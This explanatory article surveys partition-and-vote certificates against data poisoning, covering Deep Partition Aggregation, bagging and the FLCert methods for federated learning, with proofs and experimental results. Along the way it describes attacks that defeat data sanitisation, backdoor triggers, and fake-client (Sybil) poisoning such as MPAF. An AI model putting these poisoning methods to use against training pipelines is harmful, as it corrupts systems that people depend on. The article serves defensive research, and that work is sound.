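# Partition-and-vote certificates against poisoned data in federated learning, reinforcement learning, recommender systems and retrieval-augmented generation

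## The original method for classifiers: separate training sets and a majority vote (2020–2021)

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of data that a machine-learning system learns from or reads while answering, in order to change its output. This is possible wherever data comes from outsiders. For example, a spam filter learns from mail that strangers send, and a shop's recommender learns from accounts that anyone can open. Some attackers want to make the system worse overall, while others want to cause a particular mistake, such as making a fake-news classifier pass everything from a single website.

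A poisoning certificate is a proof that an attacker who corrupts at most a stated number of inputs cannot change a given output. One way to get this proof is to divide the data into separate parts, compute an answer from each part alone, and take a vote, so that a few corrupted inputs can change only a few votes. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi of the University of Maryland developed this method in 2020 for classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Other researchers have since applied it to federated learning (many clients jointly training a model), reinforcement learning from logged behaviour, recommender systems, and language models that look up documents before they answer.

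### Why testing against known attacks was not enough

Many early defences filtered the training data, throwing out points that looked odd and training on the rest. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five such filters, including one that dropped points far from the average of their class and another that dropped points far from their nearest neighbours. The filters stopped every existing attack the paper tried, so it introduced three new attacks designed to get past them. With 3% poisoned data, these raised the error of a linear spam classifier on the Enron email dataset from 3% to 24%, and the error on IMDB film reviews from 12% to 29%.

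Much of the attacks' success came from coordinating the poisoned points. A filter that drops isolated points will keep a poisoned point if a few others sit right next to it. Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, because a handful of added points barely moves an average. To get past those filters, Koh and his co-authors searched for the most damaging points that satisfied the filter's rule.

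They warned that a defence tested only against basic attacks might give a false sense of security. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, lists further attacks that broke published defences, and notes that the backdoor attacks among them tend to break the same few defences. So a defence may have no known break just because nobody has attacked it properly. A certificate limits the effect of any attack that stays within the number of poisoned examples it covers, whereas empirical robustness, meaning performance against particular attacks, doesn't limit the effect of new ones.

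### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, gave the following procedure.

1. Pick a number of parts, k. Compute a hash of each training example (a fixed function that turns the example into a whole number), divide by k, and let the remainder decide the example's part. For images, Levine and Feizi simply added up the pixel values.
2. Train one base model on each part, using nothing from the other parts.
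3. Run all k base models on the new input and count the votes for each class.
4. Return the class with the most votes. If classes tie, return the one with the lowest index number.

The hash must depend only on the example. If the defender instead assigned examples to each part in turn, following file order, one extra example at the top of the file would move every later example into a different part, and a single corruption would affect every model.

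Training also has to be deterministic, but the result of training a neural network normally depends on the order of the data and on random numbers. Levine and Feizi sorted each part before training and used the part's number as the random seed. They also fixed a small flaw in the code they started from, which rescaled images with constants computed from the whole training set, even for a model trained on a small subset. One poisoned image could therefore have slightly altered the input to every base model.

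The attacker's budget limits the total number of insertions and deletions. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part.

### The certified level and its proof

Let an attacker make ρ insertions or deletions. Each affects exactly one part, so at most ρ parts differ from before. A base model whose part is unchanged is the same model as before and casts the same vote. So at most ρ votes change. The worst case for the winning class A is that every changed vote moves from A to a rival B, which closes the gap by two each time. A still wins if

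votes(A) − ρ ≥ votes(B) + ρ + t

where t is 1 if the tie-break favours B and 0 if it favours A. Solving for the largest whole ρ gives the certified level:

certified level = ⌊(votes(A) − votes(B) − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean "round down", and B is whichever rival has the largest votes(B) + t.

If 50 models vote 31, 14 and 5, the margin is 17 and the level is half of that, rounded down to 8. If ties go against the winner, the level is (17 − 1)/2, which is also 8. Eight corruptions can bring the count to 23 against 22, and a ninth can flip it. If the vote were 30, 14 and 6, eight corruptions could produce a 22–22 tie, so the level would be 8 if the tie-break rule favours the winner and 7 if it doesn't.

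The margin can never exceed k, so no level can exceed k/2. Using many parts raises this limit, but each base model then trains on very little data, as the results of Levine and Feizi show. Their datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified level |
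|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The last column is based on certified accuracy, the standard measure in this field. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and whose certified level is at least r. Accuracy after any attack of size r is at least this high. The median level is the r at which certified accuracy falls to 50%.

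The MNIST results are impressive, but MNIST is an easy dataset. On CIFAR-10, the guarantee covers nine poisoned images out of 50,000, at 70% accuracy. Both figures are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each base model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and needs the labels from its own part only for a last step. With 1,000 parts, this variant kept 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and had a median guarantee of 392 flipped labels, but its proof assumes that the images are clean.

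Training takes less time than one might expect, because each model's training set is small. On one GPU, 50 CIFAR-10 models take an hour and a quarter, at about a minute and a half each, and 3,000 MNIST models take thirteen and a half hours. A defender can spread this work over many machines. Prediction requires extra computation for as long as the classifier is in use, since every new input has to go through all k models.

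The floor is also pessimistic because it lets the attacker use the full budget separately on each test input, whereas a real attacker has to poison one training set for all of them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, computed how many predictions a single attack can flip.

### Random subsets instead of fixed parts

In the same year, Jinyuan Jia, Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Gong of Duke University proved a similar guarantee for bagging, an old technique that trains each base model on a random subset of the data. The subsets may overlap. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jia, Cao and Gong, 2020) defines the ensemble's answer as the label that a base model trained on a random subset is most likely to give.

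If the attacker alters r of n examples, a random subset of s examples misses all of them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. The attacker may control the votes from all other subsets, so the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely labels can shrink by at most 2(1 − (1 − r/n)^s). For MNIST, with 60,000 examples, subsets of 100 and 100 altered examples, the attack reaches about 15% of subsets, and any input with a gap above roughly 0.31 keeps its label. Jia and his co-authors report a certified accuracy of 91.1% in that setting. They also extended the bound to insertions and deletions, and showed that nobody can certify a larger number of altered examples without assuming something about the base models.

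The guarantee is probabilistic because there are n^s possible subsets, too many to train a model on each. Jia and his co-authors trained 1,000 models and treated their votes as a sample. From these votes they computed a conservative lower bound on the leading label's vote share and a conservative upper bound on the runner-up's, then used both in the formula. They limited the chance that any certificate in the test set is wrong to at most 0.1%.

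That 0.1% chance of a false certificate applies to a test set of fixed size. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, point out that a deployed system keeps receiving new inputs, so its total chance of issuing a false certificate keeps growing. In their comparison on CIFAR-10 with ten poisoned examples, the fixed partition certified over 46% of test images correctly, against under 40% for random subsets. With twenty, it certified about 34%, against under 25%. The two sets of results are not exactly comparable, because Jia and his co-authors count an altered example as one corruption rather than two. Their random-subset method also allows base models whose training is random, which the fixed partition does not.

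### What the proof needs

The argument rests on three conditions, and none of them mentions images or classes.

The method requires that one corrupted unit of training data affect only a few base models. In Deep Partition Aggregation, it affects only one, because a hash of each example alone determines which model trains on it.

The certificate requires that base models whose training data is not poisoned stay the same. Fixing the random seeds ensures this, but a poisoned component that the models share can still change them all. Jia and his co-authors improved their CIFAR-10 results by using a network pretrained on a large image collection, and stated their assumption that nobody had poisoned that network.

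Each base model must have bounded influence on the combined result. In a majority vote, a hijacked model still casts only one vote. If the defender averaged raw numerical outputs instead, one hijacked model could decide the result by outputting an enormous number.

Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, restate the theorem for any objects that an attacker can corrupt, including ones that depend on one another, such as the links in a network. If one corruption can affect up to d base models, the guarantee requires that d times the number of corruptions not exceed the limit calculated from the votes.

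Gosch and his co-authors also show that the theorem is of little use when data is scarce. On Cora-ML, a standard graph dataset with seven classes, splitting the training labels into 281 parts leaves an average of four labelled nodes per part, and accuracy already drops from about 79% to about 40% with only 80 parts. All three conditions still hold there, but the proof doesn't depend on whether the base models are accurate. Their remedy is to generate extra labels and links for each part using only that part's data, so the conditions still hold.

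Other work gets stronger guarantees from the vote. Wang and his co-authors cut the data into smaller pieces and give each piece to several models. One bad example can then affect several models, but some of them already vote for the rival class, so corrupting them gains the attacker nothing. The certified share on CIFAR-10 rose by up to 3.87 percentage points, though the method trains several times as many models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) replaces the plain vote with two rounds, the second between the two leading classes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one flipped label gives the attacker full control of a base model. With base models that resist flipped labels, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than very many small ones. It is unclear how much further the guarantees can improve.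 If a conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) holds, Deep Partition Aggregation is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its base models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

### Reading a certificate forwards and backwards

The theorem compares two training sets and holds whichever one is clean. Turning either set into the other takes the same number of insertions and deletions, so one can read the certificate in both directions.

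When the votes come from clean data, the certificate guarantees that later poisoning, up to the certified level, cannot change the answer. Published certified accuracies describe this case, because researchers start with benchmarks they assume are clean.

The certificate also applies in reverse, from poisoned data to clean data, and this use matters most in practice but is easier to get wrong. The defender computes the votes from the data it has, including any poison. If the level is 8 and the attacker made at most 8 changes, then the clean data, which the defender may never have seen, would have given the same answer.

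The guarantee fails when the number of corruptions exceeds the level. Suppose the clean vote was 31, 14 and 5, and the attacker corrupted all 31 models that voted for the winner and switched their votes to the runner-up. The defender now counts 45 votes against 5 and computes a level of 19 or 20, much higher than the clean data would have given. A wide margin is therefore no evidence that the data is clean. The defender does learn that if poisoning produced an answer with level 20, the attacker needed at least 21 corruptions. Whether that is plausible depends on how hard it is to get data into the training set, which the votes don't measure.

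The backward reading also fails if the attacker has already corrupted something that the proof assumes is clean, such as the images in the label-flipping variant. If the attacker inserted examples, recovering the clean data means deleting them, so the defender needs the bound for deletions. In a backdoor attack, where the attacker also plants a trigger in the test input, the certificate guarantees the answer that a clean model would give to the input with the trigger in it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explicitly assumes that the trigger does not work on a model trained on unpoisoned data.

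A certificate does not guarantee that a prediction is correct. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, define certification as a lower bound on the number of changes to the training data needed to flip a prediction. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, object that a learner that ignores its data and always answers "negative" meets this definition however many changes an attacker makes. Their own learners certify correctness, but only by assuming that the true labelling rule belongs to a known class, which is hard to check for photographs. Certified accuracy partly answers the objection because it counts only correct predictions, but it can be measured only on test inputs with known labels.

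### What changes outside classification

To use the method beyond classifiers, researchers have to redefine the unit of corruption, the output, the aggregation rule and what is certified. In offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act from logged behaviour, *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) treats a whole trajectory as the unit of corruption and certifies either a single action or a lower bound on the total reward.

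| Setting | Unit of corruption | Output | Aggregation rule | Thing certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Training example | One class | Majority vote | The class stays the same |
| Federated learning | Client | One class | Majority vote of models from separate client groups | The class stays the same |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Logged trajectory | An action at each step | Vote on the current state, or pooled over recent states | The action stays the same, or the total reward stays above a bound |
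| Recommender systems | Fake user | A list of items | The items with the most votes fill the list | A minimum number of suitable items stay in the list |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | Retrieved passage | Text | A rule for merging answers from separate passages | The quality of the answer stays above a bound |

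## Federated learning: grouping clients and certifying the vote (2021–2022)

Deep Partition Aggregation needs a defender who holds the whole training set and can divide it into parts. In federated learning nobody holds the whole set, because the data stays with the clients that produced it, which may be phones, hospitals or companies. A central server coordinates the clients without seeing their data. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction on its Gboard phone keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses it to predict credit risk.

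Training runs in rounds:

1. The server sends the current global model to all clients, or to a random selection of them.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the trained copy and the model it received.
3. The server combines the updates and applies the result to the global model.

The most common rule for combining updates, FedAvg, averages them and gives more weight to clients with more data. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the server has one model that everyone uses.

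### Why the certificate has to count clients

An attacker can compromise real clients or sign up fake ones. A malicious client could relabel the striped cars in its training images as birds, train on them, and then scale up its update so that it outweighs the other clients' updates in the average.

A certificate that covers, say, nine poisoned examples does not protect against a malicious client. As Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) point out in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, one client can poison every example it holds, and it may hold thousands. The client can also skip training and send any list of numbers as its update, including one that no poisoned dataset would produce. Under FedAvg, one such update can move the global model wherever the attacker wants.

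Some servers replace the average with a rule that resists outliers. Trimmed mean, for example, drops the largest and smallest values of each model parameter before averaging the rest. Rules like this can limit how far malicious clients shift the parameters, but they don't guarantee that a particular prediction stays the same, and attackers have found updates that get past them and do a lot of damage.

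Cao, Jia and Gong, who had already written the bagging certificate for ordinary training sets, applied the same idea to clients in federated learning. Their method, ensemble federated learning, trains several global models on randomly drawn groups of clients and lets the models vote. A year later, *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) renamed this version FLCert-P (for "probabilistic") and added FLCert-D (for "deterministic"), which uses disjoint groups and is simpler to explain.

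### FLCert-D: disjoint groups

The server assigns each client to one of N groups by hashing the client's user ID. Each group independently trains its own global model with any federated learning algorithm. The N models then vote on each input, with the same tie-break as in Deep Partition Aggregation.

The proof is the same as for Deep Partition Aggregation, with clients in place of training examples. Since each client belongs to only one group, m malicious clients can change at most m votes. The predicted label therefore stays the same if it leads every other label by at least 2m votes, or 2m + 1 where the other label would win a tie.

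Suppose 500 group models cast 300 votes for one label, 180 for another and 20 for the rest. The margin is 120, so 60 malicious clients can at worst tie the vote at 240 each. The certified level is therefore 60 clients if ties go to the leading label and 59 if they go to the runner-up.

The certified level does not depend on how much data a client has. A phone with ten photographs and a company with a million records can each spoil at most one group, so a malicious client with more data does not weaken the certificate.

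### FLCert-P: random groups

In FLCert-P, the server forms each group by drawing k of the n clients at random, and the groups may overlap. If a model were trained on each of the C(n, k) possible groups, the share of these models that predict a given label would be its label probability. The ensemble returns the label with the highest label probability.

Now let m clients turn malicious. The groups that avoid all of them are the ones that draw only from the n − m honest clients, and there are C(n − m, k) of those. The share of groups with at least one malicious client is therefore 1 − C(n − m, k)/C(n, k). In the worst case, all of these groups used to vote for the leading label y and now vote for the runner-up z. The probability of y falls by that share and the probability of z rises by it, so y stays ahead if

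p(y) − p(z) > 2 − 2·C(n − m, k)/C(n, k)

The certified level is the largest m that satisfies this inequality.

Take 1,000 clients in groups of 10, with 50 of them malicious. The ratio C(950, 10)/C(1000, 10) is about 0.597, so about 40% of the groups contain a malicious client and the gap must exceed about 0.805. This is a lot to ask. The leading label needs more than 80% of all votes, and more than 90% if it has only one rival. Smaller groups are much harder to hit:

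| Malicious clients out of 1,000 | Groups of 10 that contain one | Gap needed | Groups of 2 that contain one | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.19 | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| 20 | 18.4% | 0.37 | 4.0% | 0.08 |
| 50 | 40.3% | 0.81 | 9.8% | 0.20 |
| 66 | 49.6% | 0.99 | 12.8% | 0.26 |
| 67 | 50.2% | impossible | 13.0% | 0.26 |

Groups of 10 can never certify the vote against 67 malicious clients, because that would require a gap above 1, which is impossible. With groups of 2, however, each model learns from only two clients' data.

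Random pairs of clients can also certify against more malicious clients than disjoint groups can with the same workload. Drawing 500 pairs from 1,000 clients puts each client in one group on average, just as 500 disjoint groups would. But 500 disjoint groups can certify against at most 250 malicious clients, because the proof must allow for each one being in a different group. Those 250 clients would appear in only about 44% of all possible pairs, because some pairs contain two of them. A unanimous vote over all pairs would withstand 292 malicious clients.

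### Estimating the vote from a sample of groups

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 clients from 1,000, so nobody can train all the groups. Cao and colleagues draw N groups, usually 500, and treat the votes of their models as a sample. (In one of their datasets, 30 people carry smartphones that record their movements. With groups of 2 there are only 435 possibilities, so they trained all of them, and the guarantee is deterministic.)

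For each test input, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Count the votes and take the leading label as the prediction.
2. Compute a lower bound on that label's true probability with the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to get a confidence bound from a count. The bound is the probability at which a count this high would occur only with a small chosen chance, α. If the true probability were lower still, the observed count would be even less likely.
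3. Subtract the lower bound from 1 to get an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, since the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.
4. If the lower bound does not exceed the upper bound, abstain, which means returning neither a label nor a certificate.
5. Otherwise, try m = 0, 1, 2 and so on until the inequality fails, and return the last m that satisfied it.

The same N models classify every test input, and each input's bound has some chance of being wrong. Cao and his co-authors limit that chance to α/d for each of the d test inputs. These chances add up to at most α, so the probability that any certificate in the test set is wrong is also at most α. With their choice of α = 0.001 and the 10,000 test images of MNIST, the limit for each image is one in ten million.

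Such strict bounds make certificates harder to obtain. Under FLCert-D, the vote of 300 to 180 certified the prediction against about 60 malicious clients. If the same vote came from 500 random groups and the test set had 10,000 inputs, FLCert-P would abstain, because the lower bound for the leading label would be about 0.48. The leading label would need at least 309 of the 500 votes to get any certificate.

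Even when all 500 models agree, the lower bound is only 0.968 and the gap between the bounds is just under 0.937. With groups of 10, certifying 60 malicious clients requires a gap of 0.926, and certifying 61 requires slightly more than 0.937. Certified accuracy on MNIST therefore falls to zero at 61 malicious clients in the 2021 experiments, although exact probabilities would allow certifying up to 66. Doubling the sample to 1,000 groups would raise the limit from 60 to only 63.

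Wang and colleagues objected that bagging's total chance of a false certificate grows with every new input. This objection also applies to FLCert-P.

Every true label probability is a whole number of groups divided by C(n, k), so Cao and his co-authors round the top label's lower bound up to the next possible value and the runner-up's upper bound down. With 435 groups, for example, a lower bound of 0.9 corresponds to 391.5 groups, so the true number must be at least 392. Rounding makes a negligible difference with 10²³ groups, but they need it to prove that their certificate is tight.

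### What tightness means here

The tightness theorem shows that the certified level is the highest that can be proved from the estimated probability bounds alone. If more clients than that are malicious, some training algorithm fits the bounds and yet lets an attack change the label or force a tie.

The proof constructs such an algorithm, whose output depends only on which clients are in the group. Before the attack, as many votes for y as possible come from groups containing clients who will later turn malicious, and as many votes for z as possible come from groups without such clients. After the attack, every group with a malicious client votes for z. The gap between y and z therefore shrinks by the full worst-case amount, and it disappears once the number of malicious clients exceeds the certified level. The proof has four cases because the votes don't always fit this arrangement. For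 example, y may have fewer votes than there are groups with malicious clients, in which case the attack leaves it with none.

No real training algorithm behaves like this, and the theorem doesn't rule out better certificates that use facts about the real algorithm. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation in *FLCert*. If a group of ten clients used a rule that provably withstood one malicious member, the attacker would need two clients to control the group. That wouldn't help groups of two, for which trimmed mean and similar rules are not defined.

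The theorem also takes the probability bounds as given, so better estimates would raise the certified level. Setting the runner-up's upper bound to 1 minus the leader's lower bound is loose when the remaining votes are spread over many labels. Suppose 350 of 500 models vote for y and the others are spread evenly over nine labels. If those proportions equal the true probabilities, the gap between y and the runner-up is about 0.67, enough to certify against 39 malicious clients with groups of 10. With the estimated bounds, the gap is below 0.2, which certifies against fewer than ten.

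The proof covers only random groups. For disjoint groups, the formula is exact in the worst case, when every malicious client is in a different group that voted for the winner before the attack. Hashing makes that placement unlikely. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 clients in 20 hashed groups. Ten malicious clients landed in 8.7 groups on average, whereas FLCert-D's certificate is computed as if they had landed in ten.

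### Repeatable training and clients that drop out

Both versions of the proof need repeatable training, so *FLCert*, like Deep Partition Aggregation, fixes the random seeds. In federated learning, the server and the honest clients must all use fixed seeds, because every client picks random batches of its own data in each round.

A fixed random seed cannot control whether a phone has a connection. The 2021 paper assumes for simplicity that the server reaches all clients in each round, and Nakada and his co-authors assume that all clients take part in every round. In *FLCert*, the server sometimes picks only some of a group's clients per round, but a fixed seed makes that choice repeatable. Neither paper by Cao and his co-authors discusses clients that drop out unexpectedly.

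Client dropout affects the certificate differently depending on its cause. If phones go offline for reasons unrelated to the attack, one can compare training with and without the malicious clients under the same pattern of absences. Groups with no malicious clients produce identical models in both cases, so the proof holds.

Dropouts become a problem if the attacker can influence them. All the groups share one server, so a malicious client that overloaded it might cause honest phones in many groups to miss a round. One client would then affect many votes, which the grouping is meant to prevent. The safest approach would be to count every honest client whose participation changed as corrupted too. A few dozen such clients could use up most of a certified level of 60. The problem is worse in FLCert-P when groups are large, because each client belongs to several of them, about five on average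 with 500 groups of 10 drawn from 1,000 clients.

### Fixed IDs and groups that nobody can rearrange

FLCert-D groups clients by hashing their user IDs because a client cannot change its ID after registration, and so cannot choose its group. The certificate would hold even if clients could choose their groups, since the proof already assumes the worst placement. The proof does require that a client cannot change the groups of other clients.

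CARVY-FL shows how easily this condition gets lost. Nakada and his co-authors designed it to fix a weakness of hashing. If each client's data covers only a few classes, a random group may have no examples of some class. In CARVY-FL, every client first trains briefly and sends an update. The server clusters these updates to guess which clients have similar data, and each group then takes one client from each cluster. The researchers concede that an attacker may manipulate its update to influence its own cluster.

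The number of groups equals the size of the largest cluster, so a client that shifts the clusters can change both the number of groups and their membership. In two of Nakada and colleagues' trials, clustering errors produced 25 groups instead of 20 even without an attacker. They compute their certificates from training runs with only honest clients, so the guarantees hold only if the server finalizes the groups before any client turns malicious.

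### Fake accounts

In many systems accounts cost almost nothing, so an attacker may control more clients than the certified level covers. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, note that an attacker can emulate many Android phones on a single computer. The fake phones need no data. In each round, they subtract the current global model from a useless random model, scale up the result, and send it as their update, which drags the global model towards the useless one. On the Purchase dataset, 10% fake clients cut accuracy by 32% even though the server used trimmed mean.

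Cao and Gong also write that the 2021 guarantee "does not consider fake clients", although the 2021 paper counts fake clients as malicious. The discrepancy probably arises because the theorem fixes the number of clients at n and lets some of them turn malicious, whereas fake accounts increase n.

For FLCert-D this makes no difference, because a new account also falls into exactly one group. The argument for FLCert-P changes slightly. If f fake accounts join n honest clients, a share q = C(n, k)/C(n + f, k) of the groups in the enlarged pool contains only honest clients, and those groups vote as before. A gap of g before the fakes joined is now at least q·g − (1 − q), so the label stays the same if g exceeds (1 − q)/q. With 1,000 honest clients and groups of 10, the label needs a gap of about 0.63 to withstand 50 added fakes, compared with 0.805 if 50 of the 1,000 turn malicious. The first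 figure is lower because all the honest clients are still there.

The certificate can handle fake accounts, as long as there are few of them. With 500 disjoint groups, even a unanimous vote certifies against at most 250 fake accounts, however many honest clients there are. The Reddit dataset in *FLCert* has 80,000 users in 500 groups, so the limit is about 0.3% of them. An attacker who cannot predict the hash that assigns accounts to groups would need around 350 accounts to reach half the groups. Forming more groups raises the limit but lowers accuracy. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) had already described how an attacker with enough fake identities, known as Sybils, can succeed against any number of honest clients if all clients have equal influence.

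How serious this is depends on the system. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) divide poisoning research into two groups. One assumes that the attacker compromises under 1% of real devices, which fits applications such as Gboard and Siri, whose operators protect well against fake accounts. The other assumes that fake clients make up more than 10%, which is plausible for applications built on less secure third-party software. Cao and Gong cite 0.01% as a typical share of compromised devices in large deployments. Among 80,000 users, that would be 8 clients, few enough for a certificate to cover, while 10% would be 8,000 clients, more than thirty times the limit for 500 groups.

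*Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025) tested an attack against FLCert on CIFAR-10 and reported an "attack impact", its measure of damage, of 83% with 10% malicious clients and 87% with 20%. These results do not contradict FLCert's theorem, because in the CIFAR-10 set-up of *FLCert*, with 100 clients in 20 groups, even a unanimous vote can be certified against at most ten malicious clients, and no vote can be certified against twenty.

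The obvious remedy is to make accounts harder to get. The survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) traces the danger of Sybils to systems that let participants join and leave freely. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested a system that checks identity before accepting any update. The system rejected every fake client, and the model's AUC was 0.873, compared with 0.874 without an attack. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

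The identity check did not protect against real clients that misbehaved. When the largest client flipped the labels in its own data, the final AUC was 0.886 and 0.874 in two runs but 0.480 in a third. When the two largest clients did so, it was 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. FedAvg gave these clients the most weight because they had the most data. Under FLCert-D, each of them could have corrupted only one group's vote, whatever the size of its dataset.

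## Federated certificates in experiments: accuracy, cost and rival guarantees

Letting each client influence only one vote lowers accuracy, because each group's model learns from few clients. Cao and colleagues measured this loss for FLCert on five datasets. CIFAR-10 and two versions of MNIST are image benchmarks, which they split among simulated clients. The other two datasets come from real users. In HAR (Human Activity Recognition), the task is to identify which of six activities, such as walking or lying down, a person is doing from smartphone sensor data. In the Reddit dataset, which holds one month of posts, the task is to predict the next word.

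| Dataset | Clients | Groups | Average clients per group | Most malicious clients FLCert-D can certify against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (both versions) | 1,000 | 500 | 2 | 250 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| HAR | 30 | 15 | 2 | 7 |
| Reddit | 80,000 | 500 | 160 | 250 |

The two MNIST versions differ in how similar the clients' data are. Each client holds about 60 images. In MNIST-0.1, a client has about six images of each digit. In MNIST-0.5, half of a client's images show one digit, and the rest are spread across the other nine.

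### More groups or better models

On MNIST-0.1, FLCert-D with FedAvg reached a certified accuracy of 81% against 100 malicious clients. For those 81% of test images, the correct digit led by at least 200 of the 500 votes, although the average model had trained on only 120 images. On MNIST-0.5, the best certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 74%.

A single global model trained with FedAvg on all the clients was more accurate than FLCert on every dataset when all clients were honest. With one malicious client, the FedAvg model's certified accuracy was zero.

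As in Deep Partition Aggregation, using more groups let FLCert withstand more malicious clients but lowered its accuracy without an attack. The 2021 experiments by Cao and colleagues show the same trade-off with group size. Random groups of ten clients gave 88% certified accuracy against 20 malicious clients on evenly split MNIST. Groups of that size reach their limit at 60 malicious clients, while pairs still certified most images against 100.

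Small groups of clients also provide less varied training data. In the most uneven split that Cao and colleagues tried in 2021, about 54 of a client's 60 images show the same digit, so a model trained on two such clients would be trained on images of almost only two digits. Voting among models trained on random groups of ten clients still certified 83% of images against ten malicious clients, because the vote makes up for digits that were rare in individual models' training data.

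Hashing also makes the groups uneven. If 1,000 clients fall at random into 500 groups, about 68 groups will get no clients, leaving their models untrained. Still, certified accuracy varied little over 50 runs with different random seeds for the hash and the training.

### Random groups against disjoint groups

Cao and colleagues chose the group size in FLCert-P so that each client had the same expected workload as in FLCert-D. On MNIST and Reddit, certified accuracy was higher with FLCert-D when few clients were malicious and higher with FLCert-P when many were.

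To certify an MNIST image against 100 malicious clients, FLCert-P needs about 400 of the 500 votes, whereas 351 are always enough for FLCert-D. FLCert-P needs more because it has to allow for sampling error. With a unanimous vote, however, FLCert-P certifies against 270 malicious clients and FLCert-D against 250.

On CIFAR-10 and HAR, FLCert-P could not certify against even one malicious client. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the small number of groups, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. Even if all 20 CIFAR-10 models give the same answer, the lower bound on that answer's probability is only about 0.45, so FLCert-P must abstain. With a test set of 10,000 images, FLCert-P needs at least 24 models to issue any certificate.

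Training a model on each of 500 random pairs of clients fixed this on HAR, and certified accuracy stayed above zero with up to 8 malicious clients out of 30. FLCert-D can tolerate at most 7. Tolerating the extra malicious client requires each phone to train in about 33 groups instead of one.

In the 2021 experiments, increasing the number of groups in FLCert-P from 100 to 500 raised certified accuracy significantly, but going from 500 to 1,000 added little. On MNIST, even a unanimous vote certifies against at most 42 malicious clients with 100 groups of ten, compared with 60 for 500 groups.

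### Other training algorithms and real attacks

Besides FedAvg, Cao and colleagues tested trimmed mean and three other rules designed to resist malicious clients. Krum keeps only the client update closest to the others. Median takes the middle value of each parameter. FLTrust gives the server a small clean dataset, here 100 examples, and the server judges the clients' updates against its own. These tests used MNIST-0.5 with 200 groups because three of the four rules are undefined for groups of two clients.

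Trimmed mean and Median gave about the same certified accuracy as plain FedAvg. This is expected, because the proof does not take the robustness of the aggregation rule into account. Krum did worse because each of its updates draws on only one client's data. FLTrust did best when few clients were malicious, because its shared clean examples made the small groups' models more accurate. But its certificate depends on those examples being clean.

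Cao and colleagues also ran real attacks. They attacked Krum, Trimmed mean, Median and FLTrust with published methods designed to ruin accuracy. For FedAvg, they assumed that one malicious client could force the combined update to zero, so that its group's model learned nothing. They also planted backdoors, including one on Reddit meant to make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

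A single global model generally matched or beat FLCert when few or no clients were malicious, but FLCert did better when more were. FLTrust was the exception because it resisted the attacks with or without groups. The FedAvg attack is much milder than the worst case in the proof, where every corrupted model votes for the runner-up.

### What training and prediction cost

The work a client does is proportional to the number of training rounds it joins. In ordinary federated learning, where the server picks a share β of the clients in each of T rounds, a client joins βT rounds on average. In FLCert-D, if a client's group trains for Te rounds and uses a share βe of its members in each, the client joins βe·Te rounds on average. In FLCert-P, a client belongs to kN/n groups on average, so it joins kN·βe·Te/n rounds.

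Each client does as much work on average as in ordinary training when kN = n and Te = βT/βe. For MNIST-0.5, Cao and colleagues took ordinary training to be 1,000 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, or an average of 100 rounds per client. FLCert with 500 pairs of clients has kN = n, so 100 rounds with all clients take the same work. With that much training, FLCert-D reached 73% certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients, one point below its best. A group's model converged in under 100 rounds, while the global model needed about 1,000 because it had to fit every client's data.

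In other settings, clients train for far more or far fewer rounds. In the 2021 MNIST experiments, each client belonged to five groups on average and trained for 3,000 rounds in each, or 15,000 in all. On Reddit, where training lasted 1,000 rounds and each round used 2.5% of a group's clients, the average client trained for 25 rounds.

FLCert and ordinary training put the same load on each client in this comparison. However, ordinary training needs only 100 of the 1,000 clients online at a time, while FLCert needs all of them in every round. This may be easy for hospitals but is harder for phones, which go offline.

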